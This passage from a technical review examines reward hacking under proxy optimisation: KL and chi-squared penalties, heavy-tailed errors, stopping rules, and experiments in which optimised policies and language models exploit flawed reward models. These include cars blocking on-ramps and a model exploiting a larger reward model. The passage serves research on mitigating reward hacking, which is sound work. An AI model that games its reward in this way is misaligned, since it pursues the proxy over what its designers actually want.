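They assume that the true value varies more than the error (a > b), and some such condition is necessary. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so the loss grows without limit as m increases, even though the error is light-tailed. But the covariance between the true value and the proxy in the whole pool is a + c = −0.5, so the two were negatively correlated before any selection. If jointly normal variables are positively correlated before selection, selection helps at any pressure.

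That guarantee does not extend to all light-tailed errors. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 if the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero for every candidate. Very high scores come almost entirely from candidates in that range, because an error with a standard deviation of 2 reaches a high threshold far more often than a true value with a standard deviation of 1. The average true value therefore levels off instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection favours the highest true values in the range.

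In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the true value is exponentially distributed, with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the error tends to be larger when the true value is smaller. Across the whole pool, the error follows a power law with density exponent b and minimum η. The average true value of the selected candidates approaches (η/m)^(b−1), so it falls to its minimum as m grows, which is "strong" in their sense.

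They stress that a lighter error tail (a larger b) makes the average true value fall faster as the threshold rises. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. This reverses the usual lesson about heavy tails, but only if pressure is measured by the threshold. The share of candidates that pass is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so the top 1% have an average true value of about 0.01 and the top 0.1% about 0.001, whatever the value of b. The link between large errors and low quality causes the damage, and the weight of the tail makes almost no difference to a designer who keeps a fixed share of candidates.

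### Why a KL penalty can fail

Training a language model differs from selecting from a pool because the optimiser can change how often each output occurs. Kwa and colleagues ask whether a KL penalty with weight β protects the true value from errors in the proxy.

Their Theorem 1 shows that it may not. Starting from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, one can raise the mean as far as one likes while keeping the KL divergence from the original distribution as small as one likes. One does this by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of outcomes above t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of t the same. This adds at least about c to the mean, because a probability of about c/t moves to values above t.

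Suppose that errors above t have probability t^(−2) under the base policy, and take c = 10:

| t | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | at least about 10 | 0.01 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | at least about 10 | 0.00015 |

The divergence is approximately the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it rose. Moving from the first row to the second multiplies that factor by 100 but increases its logarithm by less than 50%, while the new probability falls to a hundredth of its value, so the divergence falls. A stronger penalty does not help, since even with β = 1,000 the second policy gains 10 and is penalized only 0.15. (A chi-squared penalty, which depends on the factor itself instead of its logarithm, would be about 100 in both rows.) If the error is light-tailed, such a large gain requires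 a large divergence. For example, raising the mean of a standard normal error by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to a policy. At each step, the policy looks at the reweighted texts that start with the tokens written so far, and chooses the next token with the probability that it comes next in those texts.

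These policies barely change the average true value if it is light-tailed. If the true value is standard normal under the base policy, a divergence of 0.01 can change its average by at most about 0.14, and a divergence of 0.00015 by at most about 0.02. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true value stays near the baseline. This is a grade 2 loss, and the policy behaves like the base policy nearly all the time.

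Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit. As β approaches zero, the average true value under the optimal policy grows without limit. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the proxy reward. Because U is the sum of the true value and the error, this factor splits into one part for each, and the optimiser raises both. If both are standard normal, their averages each rise to 1/β, so β = 0.1 gives an average true value of 10.

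The negative result shows only that harmful policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that these are one family among many with high scores, and that training need not find them. They think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could allow the true value to grow too. A light-tailed or bounded reward rules out the problem, and the reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed.

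Bounding the reward causes problems when extreme values matter. For example, clipping a stock-trading agent's rewards would train it to treat a large loss and a ruinous one as equally bad.

Kwa and colleagues are less optimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence. They consider a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how large those errors are. Exploiting larger errors uses more of the permitted divergence, so the model must use less elsewhere, either by exploiting errors less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers back toward the baseline. When the errors are very large, lowering quality reduces the proxy reward far less than exploiting errors less often does. They therefore expect the true value to end up near the baseline, though they argue this informally and do not prove it.

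### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much a proxy must convey about what the designer wants, rather than how errors are distributed. The designer fixes a proxy reward for outcomes in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy. The paper compares choosing a policy without any information with choosing an objective that way. A policy chosen without information, such as an untrained neural network, is useless but mostly harmless, since a robot running it just falls over. An objective chosen without information is dangerous when a capable agent maximises it, because the agent succeeds in bringing about something arbitrary. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

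Let V† be the lowest acceptable true value, set no higher than the best uninformed policy achieves. Let V̄ and σ̄ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed objective. Finally, let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where attainability is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about that specific outcome if it tried. Theorem 1 states that a proxy which keeps the true value at V† or above must carry at least

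d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here d(x‖y) is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y.

In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), and the bound holds without the σ̄ term. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that a random policy leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time, and that the designer will accept 50%. Then d(0.5‖0.001) is about 4 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits. Because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in each of about a million possible situations, which takes about 4 bits per situation.

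Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the bound is prohibitive only with less favourable numbers. It rises to half a terabyte if attainability is one in a trillion. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, the paper suggests that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. This may overstate the requirement, because the bound counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe it in full, and fewer bits are needed if safe outcomes are common.

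The most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout. Theorem 2 partially relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into known cells. Rewards are the same within each cell and independent across cells, and p becomes the attainability of a whole cell. The paper argues that this need not weaken the bound, since similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

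The size of the requirement depends heavily on that argument. Suppose each cell in the example contains a million outcomes. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the requirement stays at 4 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cell 63% of the time, and the requirement drops to about 6 bits. Realistic cases presumably lie between these extremes, but the theorem does not determine where. The theorem also applies only to an objective fixed in advance, and the paper proposes updating the objective during operation as a possible remedy, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do.

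Even a proxy that carries very little information can be useful under light pressure. Theorem 3 ("Goldilocks' Law") assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and its baseline is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in actual performance, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget improves on the baseline at some positive level of pressure.

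The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple k of the true reward plus random noise. As pressure increases from zero, the true value initially rises at a rate of k times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. With two equally likely starting policies, worth 0 and 1, the variance is ¼, so k = 0.01 gives an initial rate of 0.0025 per unit of pressure. The theorem guarantees this gain only for a suitably chosen proxy, which may not be the one the designer has, and it does not establish how much pressure is too much.

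## Simulations and measurements: how often true reward falls, and what prevents it

The proofs establish what can or must happen to true value, but not how often it falls. Karwowski and colleagues estimated this frequency by simulating small decision problems in which they knew both the proxy and the true reward exactly.

### How often true reward fell

In their gridworlds, an agent moves around a square grid of up to 14 by 14 cells with exits in two opposite corners. A variant adds a cliff along the bottom row, which the agent may slip into. The other environments are problems with 2 to 512 states and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and tree-shaped problems where the agent chooses between two branches at each step.

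For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They made ten proxies by mixing increasing proportions of the other function into the true reward, and optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure. They computed the policies with value iteration, an algorithm that solves small problems almost exactly, so faulty training cannot explain a fall in true reward.

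Of the 30,400 resulting data points, 19.3% showed a drop, meaning that true reward peaked and then fell as pressure increased. (The paper's printed formula for drop height evidently has its sign reversed, since it can never be positive, yet the paper counts a drop wherever the height is above zero.)

Most of the drops seem to have been small. In follow-up experiments on random problems, the average drop, including runs with no drop, was roughly 0.01 to 0.03 according to the fitted regression lines, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference.

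The 19.3% figure depends on the mix of proxies, since a nearly correct proxy rarely causes a drop. It also depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards. The true and proxy rewards were both usually positive at the exits and negative elsewhere, so even a poor proxy had the same goal states as the true reward. A designer's mistakes may be more systematic, such as leaving community well-being out of a recommender's objective.

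### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops in true reward with the geometry of visit counts. A triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 5) can stand in for the flat-sided solid of achievable counts. Suppose the true reward is (2, 1), so a policy at (x, y) has a true return of 2x + y. The proxy reward is (1, 2), which gives a proxy return of x + 2y. The agent starts at (1, 1) and follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

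| Position | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Reaches the edge: (2.18, 3.36) | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Ends at the corner: (0, 5) | 10 | 5 |

Inside the triangle, the agent moves straight along (1, 2), which must also raise the true reward because the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. At the edge between (4, 2) and (0, 5), the agent can go no further in that direction. It can still raise the proxy by sliding towards (0, 5), but each unit of distance along the edge adds only 0.4 to the proxy and lowers the true reward by 1. The best policy for the true reward is at the other end of the edge, (4, 2), where the true reward is 10.

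This is a grade 1 loss, since 5 is above the starting value of 3. If the agent had started further along the same line, at (1.5, 2), true reward would have begun at 5 and returned to 5, a grade 2 loss. From (2, 3) it would have begun at 7 and ended at 5, a grade 3 loss. The peak and the drop are the same in all three cases, so the size of the drop does not determine the grade. The 19.3% figure therefore does not show how many simulated agents ended up worse than their baseline, a policy that chooses actions at random.

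Hitting an edge does not always cause a drop. If the true reward were y alone, sliding to (0, 5) would raise it from 3.4 to 5. For true reward to fall along an edge, the angle between the proxy and the true reward must exceed the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that edge. In the example, these angles are 37° and 10°. So a proxy closer to the true reward is less likely to cause a drop.

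The same geometry explains why the risk grows with optimization pressure. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, under steepest ascent, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases. Each new face that the agent moves along is at least as close to perpendicular to the proxy as the last, so a smaller disagreement between the rewards is enough to make true reward fall. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path because they resemble steepest ascent, but did not test this on large neural networks.

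### When to stop

If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, there is a safe place to stop. Corollary 1 tells the designer to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's vector, measured within the space of achievable visit counts. In the triangle, sin θ is 0.6 and the proxy's length is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first and 0.4 along the edge. The designer should therefore stop at the edge, where true reward is at its peak of 7.7.

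The threshold comes from a worst case. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the proxy gains ‖R₁‖ · cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward may point up to θ further away from the step, at an angle of φ + θ. It falls if that angle exceeds 90°, which happens exactly when cos φ < sin θ. (The paper's pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round, and would halt the agent in the triangle at its starting point.)

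In the simulations, the rule prevented every drop, although numerical errors left 320 of the 30,400 data points without a result. But stopping early lost an average of about 10% of the true reward in random problems, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary gridworlds and 44% in cliff worlds. These averages include the runs in which stopping early helped, so a designer who cared only about average performance would have done better to ignore the rule and optimise fully. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

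The rule gives up a lot of reward because it protects against every true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. If the true reward in the triangle were y alone, the angle would be 27° and the threshold 1.0. The designer would still stop at the edge, with a true reward of 3.4 instead of the 5 available at the corner. In the random problems, the losses were concentrated in a minority of runs, and the median loss was about 0.1%.

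The designer also needs a reliable value for θ. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle in the triangle was at most 10° would calculate a threshold of 0.39. The gain along the edge is 0.4, just above that threshold, so the designer would let the agent move all the way to (0, 5). Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. They also propose collecting more judgements when the agent reaches the stopping point, using them to narrow the angle, and then continuing.

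### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the angle with r, the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. A designer could estimate r by having experts score a sample of existing behaviour.

They derive a lower bound on the change in true reward relative to the base policy. Let Z be the true reward and Z′ the proxy, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Let μ₀ and μ be the visit counts of the base policy and the new policy, each scaled to sum to 1.

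1. The part of the proxy that does not track the true reward is E = Z′ − rZ. Under the base policy, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Under the new policy, the average of E is Σ(μ − μ₀)E. Each term of the sum is the product of √μ₀ · E and (μ − μ₀)/√μ₀.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, caps this average at √(1 − r²) · √χ². Here χ² = Σ(μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ is the chi-squared divergence between the policies.
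4. The average of E is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

This agrees with their Theorem 5.1. Gains are measured in standard deviations, and the new policy must not do anything that the base policy never does.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy is +1 in half of the base policy's visits and −1 in the other half. If a new policy visits only the high-scoring situations, in the same proportions as before, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, so true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy instead visits only one half of the high-scoring situations, the proxy gain is still 1, but χ² rises to 3 and the bound falls to −0.05. The bound is lower because the narrower policy may visit exactly the situations that the proxy overrates.

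Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case. If g is the proxy gain, their bound is r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²). It gives 0.8 for the broader policy, which is the actual gain in the example, and again gives −0.05 for the narrower one. The newer bound estimates the guaranteed gain more accurately, but it certifies no additional policies as safe, because both bounds are positive under the same condition, g > √((1 − r²)χ²).

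Both bounds assume that the rewards have finite variance under the base policy. If the proxy's error has a finite standard deviation σ, no policy can raise its average by more than σ√χ², however heavy the tail, so a chi-squared penalty works where a KL penalty fails. This protection disappears if the variance is infinite. Suppose errors above t have probability t^(−1.5), which gives a finite mean but an infinite variance, and a policy raises that probability to 10/t. The average error rises by at least about 10, while χ² is about 100/√t, which is 1 when t is 10⁴ and 0.01 when t is 10⁸. Increasing t can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without reducing the rise in average error below about 10.

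Real systems have finitely many outputs, so their variance is finite, but a similar problem can still arise. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) times √χ², where σ is now the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. An extreme error that occurs once in a trillion outputs will almost certainly be missing from a sample of a million. The designer would then underestimate σ, might overestimate r, and would therefore set the penalty too low.

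### Tests of the penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in four realistic environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and the optimised self-driving cars block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely. The proxy in a pandemic simulator omits the political damage lockdowns cause, and the proxy in a diabetes simulator gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In the fourth, they trained a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength.

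| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, there is a grade 3 loss in every environment. With the chi-squared penalty, every policy beats its base policy. Policies trained with this penalty achieve about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where a KL penalty on the states visited does better, scoring −10.24.

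The diabetes results show why the choice of penalty matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visit counts reflects that change. Penalties on actions and on visit counts are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models trained on long conversations or tool use.

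These results probably overstate how well the method works. Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who cannot measure true reward could not do. When Liu and colleagues retested the method, some of its policies still did things the base policy never did, where the guarantee does not apply. They traced this to an undertrained network that estimates how far the visit counts have moved, and training it for longer reduced the problem. Their own method, which optimises their worst-case bound, gave better worst-case results. But it also needs a value for r, which they chose by trial and which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes.

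A penalty also ties the new policy to the base policy, which is a disadvantage if the base policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests an alternative in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and a small gridworld. The method learns a correction to the proxy from judgements of which run is better, comparing runs of the optimised policy with runs of a reference policy. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. With enough comparisons, the repaired proxy produced policies that beat the reference policy in every environment, and it matched or outperformed the penalty methods. However, the judgements were generated from the simulators' true rewards, not collected from people. In the diabetes task, performance eventually fell again when the repaired proxy was optimised for longer.

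### Recommenders and language models

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they are shown. The proxy underestimates this effect but is otherwise correct. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed only in how quickly they adjusted their recommendations, the correlation between proxy and true value was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539.

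The size of that gap depends heavily on the scoring formula. A recommendation that exactly matches the user's current preference scores 100,000, and one that misses by 0.1 scores about 100, so a near-perfect match in one round can outweigh all the others combined. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence of what happens in practice. It does illustrate a difficulty for any guarantee based on past behaviour, since a correlation measured before deployment may not hold once the algorithm has changed its users.

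For language models, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for the heavy tails that can make a KL penalty ineffective. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but ambiguous on random strings of tokens. The smaller model's scores on random strings were approximately normal. They also searched for texts with exceptionally high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

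This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the researchers measured the tail of the reward rather than of its error, and a sample of 16,000 cannot rule out much rarer extremes. Light tails are also not enough to prevent a decline. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that language models trained on a learned reward model first improved and then got worse, as scored by a "gold" reward model. The decline was milder when the learned reward model was larger or had more training data. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in the reward are related to quality. Their guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes the two are unrelated.

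None of these experiments shows how often deployed systems fail. Karwowski and colleagues drew their proxies at random, and Laidlaw and colleagues took three of their four realistic environments from earlier research on reward hacking. Estimating that rate would require a sample of the proxies that companies use and an independent measurement of what those proxies are meant to achieve. Such a measurement can be hard to obtain even in a laboratory. The language-model row of the table has no result for training on the true reward because Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with enough optimisation, a model could exploit the larger reward model as well.
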